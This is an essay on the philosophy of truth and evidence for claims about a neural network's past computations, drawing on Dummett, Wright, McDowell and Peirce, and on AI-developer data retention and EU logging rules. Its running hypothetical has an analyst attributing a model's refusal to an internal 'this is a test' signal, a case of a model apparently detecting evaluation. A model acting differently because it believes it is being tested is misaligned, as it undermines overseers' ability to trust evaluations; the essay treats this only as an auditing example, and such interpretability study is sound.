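# Truth and Warrant for Claims about a Neural Network's Past Computations

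## What a claim about a past run says and what remains to check it

A claim about a neural network's past computation is a statement about what happened inside the network on one past occasion. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain in human terms what AI systems are doing, make such claims in papers. Auditors and people investigating why a deployed system misbehaved make them too. The internal activity has usually vanished by the time anyone makes the claim. Philosophers have long argued over whether a statement can still be true or false once the evidence for it has perished, such as a statement about what a long-dead king thought on a certain morning. Neural networks are an odd new case because an engineer can say exactly what kind of thing vanished, how large it was, and often how to compute something like it again.

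### How a model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector on its own. The layer adds the results of these steps to the vector before passing it on.

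The weights are the numbers that determine what these steps do. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the numbers computed along the way, and they vary with the input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a network's learned parameters as implementing algorithms that transform activations through a series of steps into an output.

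At the top of the stack, the model converts the last vector into a score z for every token in the vocabulary. Each token's probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens, where T is the temperature, a setting that spreads probability more evenly across tokens as it increases. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. A generator computes the random numbers for these draws from one starting number, the seed, so the same seed and probabilities give the same draws. In this report, a run is one execution of a model on one input, at one time, on particular hardware, from the first token of the prompt to the last token of the reply.

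At every layer, attention uses two vectors from each earlier position, a key and a value. The key determines how much a later position draws on the earlier one, and the value carries the information across. Recomputing these vectors for the whole text at each new token would waste a lot of computation, so the software stores them in a key-value cache while it generates the reply. It overwrites most of the other activations almost immediately. When the reply is complete, the software deletes the cache too, or keeps it for a while in case another request begins with the same text.

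The amount of storage required explains most of this. In a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number, saving only the vector that leaves each layer takes 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token, or about 524 MB for an exchange of 2,000 tokens. Storing the same exchange as token numbers, at four bytes each, takes 8 kB, so the activations take up about 65,000 times as much space as the text. A service that handled a million such exchanges a day would have to store 524 terabytes daily, not counting anything computed within the layers. The service doesn't need the saved activations to deliver the reply, and they also look redundant, since anyone who has the weights and the exact input can in principle recompute them.

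### A refusal and an analyst's account of it

Suppose a user asks a model to write a script that deletes the access logs on a company's server, and the model refuses. Weeks later, an analyst writes that the model's internal "this is a test" signal had exceeded its threshold, that the model took the exchange for a test, and that this caused the refusal.

The analyst's claim is about one run, not the model's general behavior. Sharkey and colleagues separate research on why a model made "this particular decision" from research on how it solves a "general class of problems". A general claim, such as that this model refuses more often when the test signal is high, can be checked almost as well without the record of any single run, because anyone with the weights can try a thousand new prompts. But confirming the general claim does not establish why the model refused in this run. If the signal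 drives ninety out of every hundred refusals of this sort, this one may still be among the other ten.

The statement that the signal exceeded its threshold is a value claim, meaning a claim that some internal quantity had a certain value in the run. An analyst might build such a signal by collecting activations from test and non-test exchanges and finding a direction w that separates the two groups. For any later run, the signal is s = w · h, where h is the activation vector at a chosen layer and position. Suppose that at layer 20, on the last token of the request, s was 4.1 and the threshold was 3.0. The value claim depends only on arithmetic on numbers that were in the machine's memory, so it would be correct even if "this is a test" were a bad name for whatever w picks out.

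"The model took the exchange for a test" is a content claim, a statement about what the model represented or believed. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal item that does the representing, from its content, the thing represented. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both. This makes it easy to measure a vehicle and assume its content without noticing the assumption.

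The content claim adds a lot to the value claim, and it can be false even when the value claim is true. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, an active concept of a test fits "this is a test", "this is not a test" and "suppose this were a test". Whether a language model believes anything is also controversial, but the content claim about the refusal doesn't require belief. It requires only a state from the broader class that Chalmers calls generalized propositional attitudes. Even a thermostat plausibly has these, since it represents a temperature and aims at one.

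Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, from dispositional attitudes, which are standing ones. In a network, the activations would encode occurrent attitudes and the weights would encode dispositional ones. A general readiness to regard strange requests as tests would therefore outlive the run for as long as the weights do, but the judgement that this request was a test was lost with the activations.

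The last part of the analyst's account is the causal claim that an internal state produced the refusal, or that the refusal needed it. One can be true without the other. If a separate signal for harmful requests was also high, and would have been enough on its own, the test signal may have produced the refusal even though the model would have refused without it. Williams and colleagues hold that a mechanistic explanation shows how a phenomenon arises from causal interactions among parts, and they value such explanations because people can learn from them what would change if they intervened. An analyst who makes a causal claim about the refusal is therefore also making a claim about what would have happened under other conditions, and a log contains only what did happen.

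### What can survive a run

How much of this anyone can check depends on what remains from the run. The table shows what appears checkable at first sight, taking each claim as the analyst made it, about that one refusal.

| What survives | Value claim | Content claim | Causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record: the stored activations | Read the number off | Interpret the stored activations | Needs the weights too, to lower the signal and compute onward |
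| Reproducible record: weights, complete input, seed and execution settings, but no activations | Compute it again, if the numbers repeat | Interpret the recomputed activations | Repeat the run with the signal lowered |
| Partial record: weights and transcript, with some execution settings lost | Estimate it | Interpret an approximation | Test what the model does in closely similar runs |
| Outputs only: the transcript, with the weights gone or out of reach | No direct check | Infer it from the wording | Infer it from the wording, weakly |
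| Nothing: no transcript, whatever became of the weights | No check | No check | No check |

When the record is partial, whether an analyst can tell that a value exceeded a threshold depends largely on how far the value was from the threshold. If recomputations under various plausible settings give 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2, the analyst has good reason to think that the original figure was above 3.0. If the results had varied by the same amount around 3.001, the analyst could not tell whether the original figure was above or below 3.0.

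Content claims are harder to check than value claims, even in the top row. Chalmers compares interpreting a network to what philosophers in the 1970s called radical interpretation, which means working out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. David Lewis allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about the stranger, while Donald Davidson allowed only the behaviour. An analyst with a full record and the weights is roughly in Lewis's position, and one with only a transcript is in Davidson's. Both still have to infer from their evidence what the subject believed, and people who agree on every activation could disagree about the answer.

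Chalmers proposes "thought logging", which means building systems that log an AI's most relevant attitudes over time, and regards it as a long-term project. Such a log might help check claims about past runs, because an entry such as "judged: this is a test" would remain after the activations were gone. But the entry would be only as reliable as the interpretation method used to produce it, and without the activations nobody could apply a better method later.

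The levels also depend on who is asking. A developer may have a partial record of a run when the customer has only its outputs.

### Retention in practice

For ordinary commercial use, developers keep text for weeks and internal activity for hours at most. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its programming interface (API) for up to 30 days, or longer if needed to comply with the law or protect its services. The logs may contain prompts, responses and derived data such as the outputs of automated classifiers. Approved customers can have their content excluded. The only activations the company lists are the keys and values in the key-value cache. To speed up processing, prompt caching may store these in encrypted form on the machines that ran the model for up to 24 hours. An investigator who obtained them in that time would have part of a full record.

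Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a similar default for the Claude models. The company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, special agreements and enforcement of its rules. If its classifiers flag a chat as a violation, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, so the scores can outlast the chat by five years. For private users, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company deletes chats from back-end storage within 30 days after the user deletes them, but it may keep de-identified copies for up to five years if the user allows training on their chats.

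Safety work has created pressure to keep more data. Since 9 June 2026, under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has kept prompts and outputs of its most capable class of models for 30 days, even for business customers who previously had zero retention, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. By contrast, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an OpenAI system, then in testing with early customers, that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends the company a narrow safety signal while preserving zero retention. Both approaches concern text, and keeping prompts and outputs for 30 more days does not preserve any activations.

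A model's weights are more likely to survive than the text of a run. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. This does not guarantee access to the models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that this model, retired on 5 January 2026, remains open to paying users and by request on the API, but does not promise the same for every later model. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, leaving the API unchanged for the time being. A record of a run also requires the text. A year after an ordinary Claude API call, Anthropic should still have the weights, but the only copy of the exchange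 may be the customer's, if the customer kept one.

The European Union's AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Under Articles 19 and 26, in the text of the Council of the European Union, the providers of such systems and the organisations that deploy them will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Under Regulation 2026/1744, signed on 8 July 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the duties only if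 their design later changes significantly.

Article 12 refers to events and does not mention activations. It is most specific about remote biometric identification, where the log must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. A log could meet all of these requirements without containing any of the network's internal values.

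### Truth, warrant and the missing record

A claim is true if things were as it describes them. Warrant is evidence good enough to entitle someone to assert a claim. An analyst who trusted a normally reliable logger had warrant for a false claim if the logger malfunctioned and recorded 4.1 when the signal was 2.2. A true claim can also lack warrant, as when someone guesses correctly that the signal in another run was above the threshold.

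Bivalence is the principle that every statement of a given kind is either true or false. It seems safe to assume for value claims, since a number stored in two bytes either exceeds 3.0 or does not. It is less secure for content claims, because a model's state might be a borderline case of representing an exchange as a test, just as some men are borderline cases of baldness. Bivalence would then be in doubt even if every activation had been saved. Value claims are therefore the better test case, because if one lacks a truth value after the record is gone, the reason is not vagueness.

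A truth is verification-transcendent if it could hold although nobody is able to establish it. If the record makes a run reproducible, somebody could check the signal even if nobody ever has. But if the refusal happened two years ago, the activations were overwritten within the hour, the transcript was deleted on schedule, and no copy of the user's input survives, nobody can check the claim that the signal exceeded 3.0. The question is then whether there is still a fact that makes the claim true or false. It is natural to reply that the signal either exceeded 3.0 or didn't, and that we can no longer tell which. A sceptic may ask what calling the claim "true" adds when everything that could have counted for or against it is gone. An investigator who records the answer as "unknown" has sided with the first view, because the word implies that there is something to know.

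## Whether a past-tense claim can be true after its evidence is gone

Most investigators would write "unknown" beside the vanished signal without further thought. The British philosopher Michael Dummett (1925–2011) gave the best-known reasons for hesitating. In "The Reality of the Past" (1969), he asked what entitles anyone to assume that a statement about the past is true or false regardless of what has happened to the evidence for it. Dummett and the philosophers who answered him wrote about rain, battles and dinosaurs in these works, not neural networks, so the applications to networks here extend their arguments.

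### The manifestation argument

Dummett started from Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*, knowing what a word means is being able to use it correctly. A person's understanding of a sentence must therefore show in how they use it. Otherwise, nobody could teach that understanding or check that two speakers shared it.

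Speakers use a sentence by responding to circumstances they can recognise. They assert it when they meet evidence for it, deny it when they meet evidence against it, and hold back when they have neither. In an example from *A guide to reading “The Reality of the Past”*, someone points at a dog and says "Look, a bird!", and a companion answers "Don't be silly". The answer shows that the companion understands the sentence.

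Realists about the past hold that a past-tense statement can be true even if nobody could ever find out. They think that understanding the statement means knowing what condition would make it true, and that this condition might hold undetectably. But nobody can respond to a condition that nobody can detect, so a speaker's behaviour could show only a grasp of what counts as evidence, not a grasp of the undetectable condition. Dummett's anti-realist concludes that understanding a statement about the past consists in sensitivity to evidence, and that we could not have learned a notion of truth for such statements that goes beyond evidence. Richter (2004), in *The Reality of Tense*, notes that the realist must explain both how people acquire knowledge of conditions that may hold without anyone being able to recognise them, and how people show that they have this knowledge.

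Crispin Wright, who has both developed and criticised Dummett's position, put the second demand as a comparison. In *Strawson on Anti-Realism* (1979), he imagined one speaker with the full realist conception and another who knows only when evidence warrants asserting or denying a sentence, alone or in combination with others. He asked what the first could do that the second could not. P. F. Strawson had answered that a rational speaker who sees that evidence is unavoidably absent can say "we shall never know whether p or not". Wright replied that this too is a response to a recognisable situation, so it doesn't distinguish the two speakers. An investigator who writes "unknown" on a form has so far only recognised that the evidence is missing.

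Pataut stresses in *Realism, Modality and Truths about the Past* that Dummett's anti-realist agrees that we understand "Caesar crossed the Rubicon". The anti-realist disputes the supposition that the sentence may be true whether or not anyone could recognise that it is. This position differs from the old doctrine that unverifiable sentences are meaningless.

### What happens to bivalence

Dummett's model was intuitionism, a philosophy of mathematics founded by L. E. J. Brouwer, which holds that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a proof of it. If nobody has proved or refuted a conjecture, an intuitionist has no guarantee that a proof or a disproof exists, and so does not assume that the conjecture is either true or false.

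*On Time chez Dummett* (Butterfield 2012) considers the statement that it rained on the battlefield of Hastings eleven days before the battle. Someone can measure next week's rain there with a gauge, but can only look for surviving traces of rain in 1066, and may find none. Realists and anti-realists agree that if a statement is true, something makes it true. Realists allow that something to lie anywhere in time, while anti-realists require it to be evidence that is available when the statement is made or that comes to light later. On the anti-realist view, if there is no such evidence, nothing makes the statement about Hastings true or false.

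The anti-realist can still accept that it either rained or didn't. Dummett described T, who is an anti-realist about the past but not about the present. The *Guide* illustrates T's view with the two princes who died in the Tower of London. Suppose the evidence leaves just two possible histories, one in which Richard III killed them and one in which Henry, Earl of Richmond, did. T counts a statement as absolutely true only if it holds in every possible history. "Richard killed them or he did not" holds in both, so T counts it as absolutely true, but "Richard killed them" and "Richard did not kill them" each hold in only one, so T counts neither as absolutely true.

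Wright's *Dummett and Revisionism* developed this into a more general proposal. A simple statement about the past is true if it holds in every consistent history that is detailed enough to settle it and that we have no present reason to doubt. This promises to preserve classical logic for the past, including "p or not p", even though bivalence fails for many statements. In the refusal example, the signal might be 4.1 in one acceptable history and 2.2 in another, but "it exceeded 3.0 or it didn't" would be true in all of them. Telling the sceptic that the deleted signal either exceeded 3.0 or didn't therefore does not settle the matter, since T can say the same.

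Wright also found a gap in a common inference. Anyone who holds that every statement of a certain kind is true or false, although we cannot guarantee a verdict on each, has admitted that we cannot guarantee that every truth can be known. It doesn't follow that some truth may be unknowable. That conclusion needs a step from "we cannot guarantee that p" to "possibly not p", which an intuitionist rejects. For example, investigators who have not yet searched every backup cannot promise to find the transcript of a run, but they have not shown that it cannot be found.

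The point is a weaker defense when the example rules out any evidence. Dummett's Jones died without ever facing danger, so nobody can have grounds for calling him brave or not brave. If the deletion was complete, the refusal is the same kind of case, and anyone who insists that a claim about that signal must be either true or false seems committed to a truth for which there can be no evidence.

Wright, crediting John McDowell, also notes that believing in undetectable truths does not commit anyone to bivalence, because some statements are vague. One could hold that there are undetectable facts about whether a model took an exchange for a test, and also that the question has no answer in borderline cases.

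### Truth-value links

The realist's main reply to Dummett appeals to what philosophers call a truth-value link between tenses. If "Dummett is in his college room" is true at some moment in 1969, then "Dummett was in his college room in 1969" is true in 1970. The *Guide* adds a hypothetical bomb that falls on Oxford in December 1969 and destroys all evidence of his movements. The link still holds, because it connects one truth with another and does not involve evidence. According to the realist, anyone who learns the link learns what it is for a past-tense statement to be true without evidence. Likewise, if "the signal exceeds 3.0" was true during the run, "the signal exceeded 3.0" is true two years later, even if the records have since been deleted.

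An anti-realist can't simply reject the links. Wright thinks that without them we would have no clear idea of how tensed language works, although Richter doubts that they are so fundamental. Dummett kept the links and related truth to the evidence available to whoever is assessing the statement. According to *The reality of the past* (2022), a lecture handout, the anti-realist should hold that a past-tense statement is true if there is evidence for it now, rather than that it is true only if there is evidence when someone makes it.

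Suppose a log showing a signal of 4.1 still exists today. The anti-realist can then say that the present-tense statement made during the run was true and that a past-tense statement made next year will be true, even if somebody deletes the log tonight. If somebody does delete it, the anti-realist will call neither statement true next year. The link between the two statements still holds, because on any given date the anti-realist gives both the same verdict.

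The realist will object that the verdicts themselves conflict, since the anti-realist calls the statements true this year and withdraws that verdict next year. Dummett replied that comparing the verdicts would require a standpoint outside time, which nobody has. He also suggested that the anti-realist will mean something different by "true" next year.

Wright found this unacceptable. If "true" changes its meaning with the date, people who make opposite claims centuries apart do not contradict each other, and it becomes hard to explain how knowledge grows by correcting old mistakes. John Campbell defended Dummett's anti-realist, who can at least compare both claims from the present. Richter objects that we want to assess what a statement meant when somebody made it, but does not find either position clearly better. An auditor has reason to agree with Wright. If a March incident report lists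 the signal as above 3.0 and a December review lists it as below, the review corrects the report only if both are about the same thing.

An anti-realist can deny that meanings change. In answer to Strawson, Wright considers the sentence "Lord Anglesey had his leg shot off at Wellington's side". The lord's valet could assert it from memory, while we need historical documents, but Wright sees no reason to call the sentence ambiguous because of this. Part of understanding the past tense is knowing how the grounds for asserting something change as time passes.

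McDowell replied in "On 'The Reality of the Past'" (1978) that Dummett demands too much manifestation of understanding. Past-tense sentences consist of reusable parts. Someone might show that she understands "the signal exceeds 3.0" by reading a live monitor, and that she understands the past tense by talking about yesterday's weather. On McDowell's view, she then also understands "the signal exceeded 3.0" when it is said of a run that left no evidence, although she cannot show it in that case.

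Richter answers McDowell with an example from Wittgenstein. We understand "it is 12 noon" and "on the sun", but "it is 12 noon on the sun" may make no sense. This proves that understanding the parts of a sentence is not always enough to understand the whole, but it is a weak objection to McDowell. We can explain why the sentence about the sun fails, because the sun's position in the sky fixes noon. The critic would have to give a comparable reason why the past tense stops making sense when traces disappear. Wright has a better objection, which Pataut quotes and accepts, that knowing what it is for a condition to hold undetectably is not straightforwardly the same kind of thing as the ability to recognise conditions. Practice with live monitors develops that ability, but the realist still has to explain how it also yields the knowledge.

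Pataut therefore argues instead from our everyday and scientific theories of nature. According to these theories, the relation between a past event and its traces is contingent and sometimes fails. He infers that a statement about the past could be true with no evidence for it. Neural networks illustrate the premise well, because a storage setting determines whether anyone can later read a run's activations, and that setting need not affect the run's arithmetic.

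An anti-realist can accept that traces are lost and still resist the conclusion that a claim can be true without them. The argument depends on truth being separable from evidence, which is the point in dispute. But the anti-realist then has to explain an odd result. If two runs perform the same arithmetic and only one leaves a log, there is a truth about the signal in that run but not in the other.

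### Truth as what could have been verified

Dummett never welcomed his early conclusion and later called it "repugnant", because it meant that events with no surviving traces or memories were "expunged, not merely from our knowledge, but from reality itself". In *Truth and the Past* (2004) and "The Justificationist's Response to a Realist" (2005), he tried to explain truth in terms of justification without denying the reality of such events.

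His argument for the change starts from the logical point that a valid argument passes truth from its premises to its conclusion, but not always the means of checking it. Leonhard Euler showed that nobody could cross all the bridges of Königsberg without crossing at least one twice. If an observer at each bridge leaves after seeing a certain walker cross it, and later reports the crossing without giving the time, the reports establish that the walker crossed every bridge. By Euler's proof, he crossed at least one twice. Nobody can now find out which one, although somebody who had followed him could have told us.

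The same thing can happen with a log that keeps only the average of a signal over two tokens. If the average is 3.5, at least one of the two values must have been above 3.0, but the log doesn't show which. Someone who equated truth with what we can verify now would have to reject sound inferences like these. Dummett therefore widened the definition of truth to include what could have been verified.

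In *Dummett and the Problem of the Vanishing Past*, Moretti states the resulting criterion for observable events: a statement is true if and only if an observer suitably placed in space and time would observe that things are as it describes. The observer may use instruments, so for a value claim the observer could be an engineer monitoring layer 20 during the run. Dummett also considered observers who disturb what they observe, and suggested that they use a telescope or camouflage. The engineer's monitor would likewise need to avoid disturbing the run, since changing the order of the calculations might alter the number being read.

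This view resembles realism, but Dummett denied that it makes every value claim true or false. A monitor would surely have shown either a number above 3.0 or a number not above it, but in his view a counterfactual about an absent observer holds only if there is some ground for asserting it. If there is no ground for saying that the monitor would have shown more than 3.0, and none for saying that it wouldn't, the value claim is neither true nor false. Dummett added that we could never know that a claim is neither true nor false.

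One consequence is that a statement can be decidable in the present tense but not in the past tense. During the run, an engineer who could attach a monitor is entitled to say that the signal either exceeds 3.0 or does not, even if she doesn't check. After the run, she is not generally entitled to hold that the corresponding past-tense statement is determinately true or false.

The answer depends largely on what counts as a ground for a claim. Dummett distinguished direct evidence, which is observation of the event itself, from indirect evidence, which supports the claim that a suitably placed observer would have had direct evidence. In Moretti's example of indirect evidence, a dead parrot lies on the couch, with feathers all over the lounge and in the cat's claws. Nobody saw the cat kill the parrot, but anyone there would have. Dummett based the distinction partly on mathematics, where a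 demonstration can show that a direct proof is available before anyone has written it out.

In "Justification, Realism and the Past" (2005), Christopher Peacocke objected that the mathematical distinction does not carry over to the past. He argued that attempts to apply it there either give past-tense statements the wrong truth conditions or rely on notions that Dummett's position cannot supply. The difficulty is that someone with an indirect argument about a sum can still do the sum, but nobody can go back and watch the cat.

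Peacocke's own view was realist. In *Being Known* (1999) he held that "Yesterday it rained" is true if and only if yesterday had the same property that today must have for "It is now raining" to be true. Applied to a network, "the signal exceeded 3.0" is true of a past run if and only if that run had the property that a run under observation must have for "the signal exceeds 3.0" to be true, whether or not any evidence survives. Richter objects that this account treats times as things with properties and relies heavily on intuition. The account also does little to answer Dummett's original question of how speakers show that they grasp such a condition when no one can detect that it holds.

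Dummett replied in a 2005 article. He accepted an external world that affects observers through physical stimuli, and he did not reduce physical things to experiences. Any reason to believe that a physical state existed is therefore also a reason to believe that somebody could have observed it, so an anti-realist can talk about possible observations wherever there is evidence. But Dummett held that where there is no evidence, assuming a definite answer about what an observer would have found means assuming realism.

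Moretti's objection starts from this concession. Feathers and bloodstains are as perishable as any other traces. While they last, they guarantee that an observer would have seen the cat kill the parrot, so the statement that it did is true. Then the owner cleans the room, the cat licks its claws, and everybody forgets. Nothing now supports the counterfactual, so we are no longer entitled to count the killing as part of reality. Although the definition of truth no longer mentions present traces, the past still disappears when they do. Replying that an observer would still have seen something definite would not help, because Dummett called that a realist assumption.

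Moretti also reports Kristie Miller's suggestion that the past might appear to change as well as vanish, because new evidence can overturn old evidence. Suppose an analyst recomputes the signal on Monday and gets 4.1, then on Thursday finds a record of a memory fault on the original machine. If Monday's evidence had guaranteed that the signal was 4.1, that claim would have been true for only three days. It is more sensible to say that the analyst had warrant on Monday and lost it on Thursday, but then a claim's warrant can change while its truth does not.

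Moretti thinks no refinement is likely to help if the observer has roughly human powers. An all-knowing observer would solve the problem, but Dummett wanted an account of truth for beings like us. Some accounts appeal instead to a future in which inquiry has gone as far as it can, as Charles Peirce did. Others appeal to warrant that would survive any new information, which Wright calls superassertibility.

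### Whether a forward pass is a calculation or an event

Dummett gave a reason for treating sums and rainstorms differently. The conditional "if somebody applied this decision procedure, the answer would be yes" is plausibly either definitely true or definitely false even if nobody ever applies the procedure, because each step determines the next and nothing outside interferes. Going to a place and looking is different, because what one finds there depends on factors outside the procedure.

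A forward pass, in which an input passes once through the layers of a network, looks like a decision procedure. It is a finite number of multiplications, additions and other fixed operations, each with its own rounding rule. Given a reproducible record, someone could in principle calculate the signal by hand. The claim "This program, on this input, yields a signal above 3.0" is then as decidable as a long multiplication, and the anti-realist can agree that it is true or false before anyone checks.

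But the analyst claimed that the signal exceeded 3.0 in that run. A run is a physical event, and hardware can fail. A computer stores 4.1 in binary as approximately 1.025 × 2². If a fault had flipped the one bit that distinguishes an exponent of 2 from an exponent of 1, the stored number would have become about 2.05. The program, executed correctly, would still yield 4.1 on that input, but the signal in that run would have been below the threshold, and the later layers would have used that lower value.

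Recomputing a signal establishes its value in the original run only if we also assume that the original machine executed the program correctly, which is an ordinary empirical claim about the past. If a bit flipped during the run, the investigator is still asking about that run, and the faulty value is the one that may have affected the reply. This differs from multiplication, where a pupil's mistake doesn't change the right answer.

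There may be good evidence for the premise. The machine's error log may contain nothing unusual, and the recomputed reply may match the transcript word for word. The match supports the premise but doesn't prove it, because a fault could have changed the signal without changing the text. Another reason to check the premise is that real systems do not always repeat their numbers exactly, even when no hardware is faulty.

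If the recomputed reply differs from the transcript, the investigator has reason to think that one of the executions went wrong, or that the record of the settings is incomplete, even though she observed neither. Wright retells a similar example of Dummett's about people who can count but have not learned to add. At first they say that somebody miscounted only if they observe the mistake. Once they can add, they also say so when the totals disagree, even if nobody saw a mistake.

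In Dummett's later terms, recomputing a value from a reproducible record gives direct evidence about the program and indirect evidence about the run. That evidence can be strong enough for an anti-realist to call the value claim true. A realist can agree that the claim is true but disagree about what makes it true. Wright, in *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, describes a more basic realist thought, that the truth is settled independently of any investigation. One can hold this even about statements anybody could check. A realist will say that the number in memory made the claim true two years ago and that the recomputation only revealed it.

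If the surviving record omits the number format and the software version, both of which affect rounding, "the program" no longer picks out a single procedure. The conditional "if somebody ran the program again, the signal would exceed 3.0" then leaves out factors that affect the result. Dummett remarked that even the most resolute realist would not assume that such a conditional is definitely true or false. The realist therefore has to base the claim about the signal's past value on the original run, which had particular settings whether or not anybody recorded them.

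An anti-realist can reason from T's possible histories. If every plausible combination of settings gives a signal between 4.0 and 4.2, and there is no sign of a fault, the signal exceeded 3.0 in every acceptable history, so the claim is true. If the results range from 2.9 to 3.1, the claim holds in some histories and fails in others, so it is neither true nor false. If an engineer then found the old configuration file and narrowed the results to 3.05, the claim would become true. Wright accepts that statements can become true and stop being true on this kind of semantics. A realist would say the engineer had learned something that was true all along, and the engineer would surely say the same.

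A forward pass therefore resembles a decision procedure when we ask what a fully specified program yields, but an observation when we ask what happened in a particular run. The resemblance to an observation grows as details of the run are lost. The value of a lost setting, or whether a bit flipped, depends on the state of one machine on one day, which is the kind of outside factor Dummett had in mind.

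### The refusal after everything has gone

Suppose, finally, that the activations, transcript, input, weights and machine logs are all gone, and the only remaining evidence is a colleague's memory that the model refused a request two years ago. Both sides can accept that the refusal happened, since memory is evidence, but they disagree about the signal.

The realist must say that "the signal exceeded 3.0" is either true or false and that nobody will ever know which. The right entry on the form is "unknown." The realist must also answer the manifestation argument. Despite Wright's objection, the best available answer is probably McDowell's: speakers show that they understand "exceeded 3.0" in cases they can check, and nothing suggests that the words mean something else in this one. For value claims, accepting a truth that nobody can know seems better than making the truth about a past number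 depend on how long its records were kept.

Dummett's early anti-realist must say that nothing now available makes the value claim true or false. If he shares T's view, he may add that the signal either exceeded 3.0 or didn't, but he cannot say that the deletion removed a fact about which of the two happened. Dummett's other early character, G, is an anti-realist about everything, including the present. G can say that somebody destroyed evidence only if there is evidence of the destruction, such as the colleague's memory of the clean-up. Even then, G would find it confused to suppose that the signal was high and that no trace of this remains.

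The later Dummett can say that the claim would be true if there were grounds for holding that a monitor would have shown more than 3.0. Without grounds either way, he must refuse to assume that the claim is either true or false. He also holds that we never know that a statement lacks a truth value, so he cannot write "no fact of the matter" on the form and can write little more than "not established either way".

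His criterion gives less guidance on the rest of the analyst's account. Moretti notes that it applies only to statements that could report observations. The content claim and the causal claim are not obviously statements of this kind, because no observer of the run could have directly seen how the model represented the exchange or what it would have done if the signal had been lower.

If the weights had survived and the colleague remembered roughly what the request was, the anti-realist could also use inductive arguments, which Dummett allowed as indirect evidence. Tests might show that the signal exceeds 3.0 in 90% of refusals of such requests. A realist could then say that the signal probably exceeded 3.0 in this run, meaning that there is a definite fact about whether it did, and that it probably did. The anti-realist would have to decide whether 90% is enough to make the claim about this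 run true, and it is hard to see why any percentage below 100 would be enough.

Neither side may treat the deletion as a reason to deny the claim. Wright considers a rule, adapted from intuitionism, that lets us deny a statement once we can show that no evidence for it will ever be available. He objects that if the Four Minute Warning sounded, Britain's planned alert before a nuclear attack, we could then deny almost everything still undecided. A deletion order would have the same effect on a smaller scale. Under the rule, an auditor could deny both that the signal had exceeded 3.0 and that it had stayed at or below 3.0, because the evidence was gone.

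## Truth as lasting assertibility, and when assertion is warranted

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American founder of pragmatism, tied truth to inquiry rather than to the evidence anyone holds today. Klemick, in *Of Hopes and Hinges*, states Peirce's principle that if a hypothesis is true, people who inquired into it long enough and well enough would come to believe it. A claim could then stay true through a period when nobody had evidence for it, which Dummett's early anti-realist couldn't allow.

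### Buried secrets

Peirce saw that lost evidence was a problem for his view of truth. In 1878 he asked what the view implied about forgotten details of history, the lost books of the ancients and other "buried secrets". He replied that it was "unphilosophical" to suppose that a question with a clear meaning would stay unsettled if investigation were carried far enough. Klemick doubts this and gives the example of how many times Winston Churchill sneezed in 1945, which comes from Cheryl Misak, a leading interpreter of Peirce.

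Misak defends Peirce by stressing the word "would". As Dabay (2016) explains the defence in *Knowability, the end of inquiry, and epistemic hope*, Peirce claimed only that people would find every truth if they kept inquiring, not that they actually will. This works well for a reproducible record that nobody reruns, but does little for a deleted run, since an inquiry that began today could continue forever and find nothing. Klemick reports that Misak also, at least sometimes, reads the principle as an account of what we expect when we call something true, not as a definition of truth. Such expectations might allow exceptions, but Klemick cites passages in which Peirce allows none and holds that a question inquiry would never settle has no true answer.

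Klemick's main objection is that Peirce needs a reason to believe that inquiry would recover the truth about every lost fact, and nobody has one. Those facts include every signal in every run that any company has deleted. An analyst can't rule out that a forgotten backup of the refusal exists somewhere, but that possibility doesn't show that inquiry would recover them all.

Peirce later weakened his view, holding only that an inquirer must hope that her question has an answer she can find. In the same way, a whist player with three cards left may play as if the other cards lie in the one way that lets her win, without believing that they do. Peirce denied that needing an assumption is evidence for it, remarking that needing $500 in the bank to cover his cheques had never affected his balance. He also refused to assert in general that either a proposition or its negation is true. On this later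 view, an investigator has a good reason to search the last backup, but no reason yet to say that there is a truth about the signal for her to find.

### Ideal conditions and their side effects

In the 1980s, Hilary Putnam explained truth as idealised rational acceptability, and denied that any one set of conditions would be ideal for every question. *Truth as Sort of Epistemic* (Wright, 2000) sets out the resulting proposal that a statement is true if and only if people would believe it after examining it in conditions good enough for that statement. For "There is a chair in my study", such conditions would be met by being in the study with good light and working eyesight. For the value claim about the refusal, they would be met by watching a monitor on layer 20 during the run.

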